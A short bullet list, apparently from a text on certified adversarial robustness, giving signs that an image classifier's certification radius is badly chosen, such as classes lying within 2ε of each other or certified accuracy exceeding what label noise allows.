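- The team took the number from images of a different size or from another norm.
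- Nobody has looked at images altered by the full radius, or people have seen only random noise and attacks made to fool a model.
- Two correctly labelled images of different classes are no more than 2ε apart.
- Certified accuracy is higher than 1 − v, so some of the certificates must guarantee wrong answers.
- On images that people have relabelled, the certified model does worse than a similar model with no defence.
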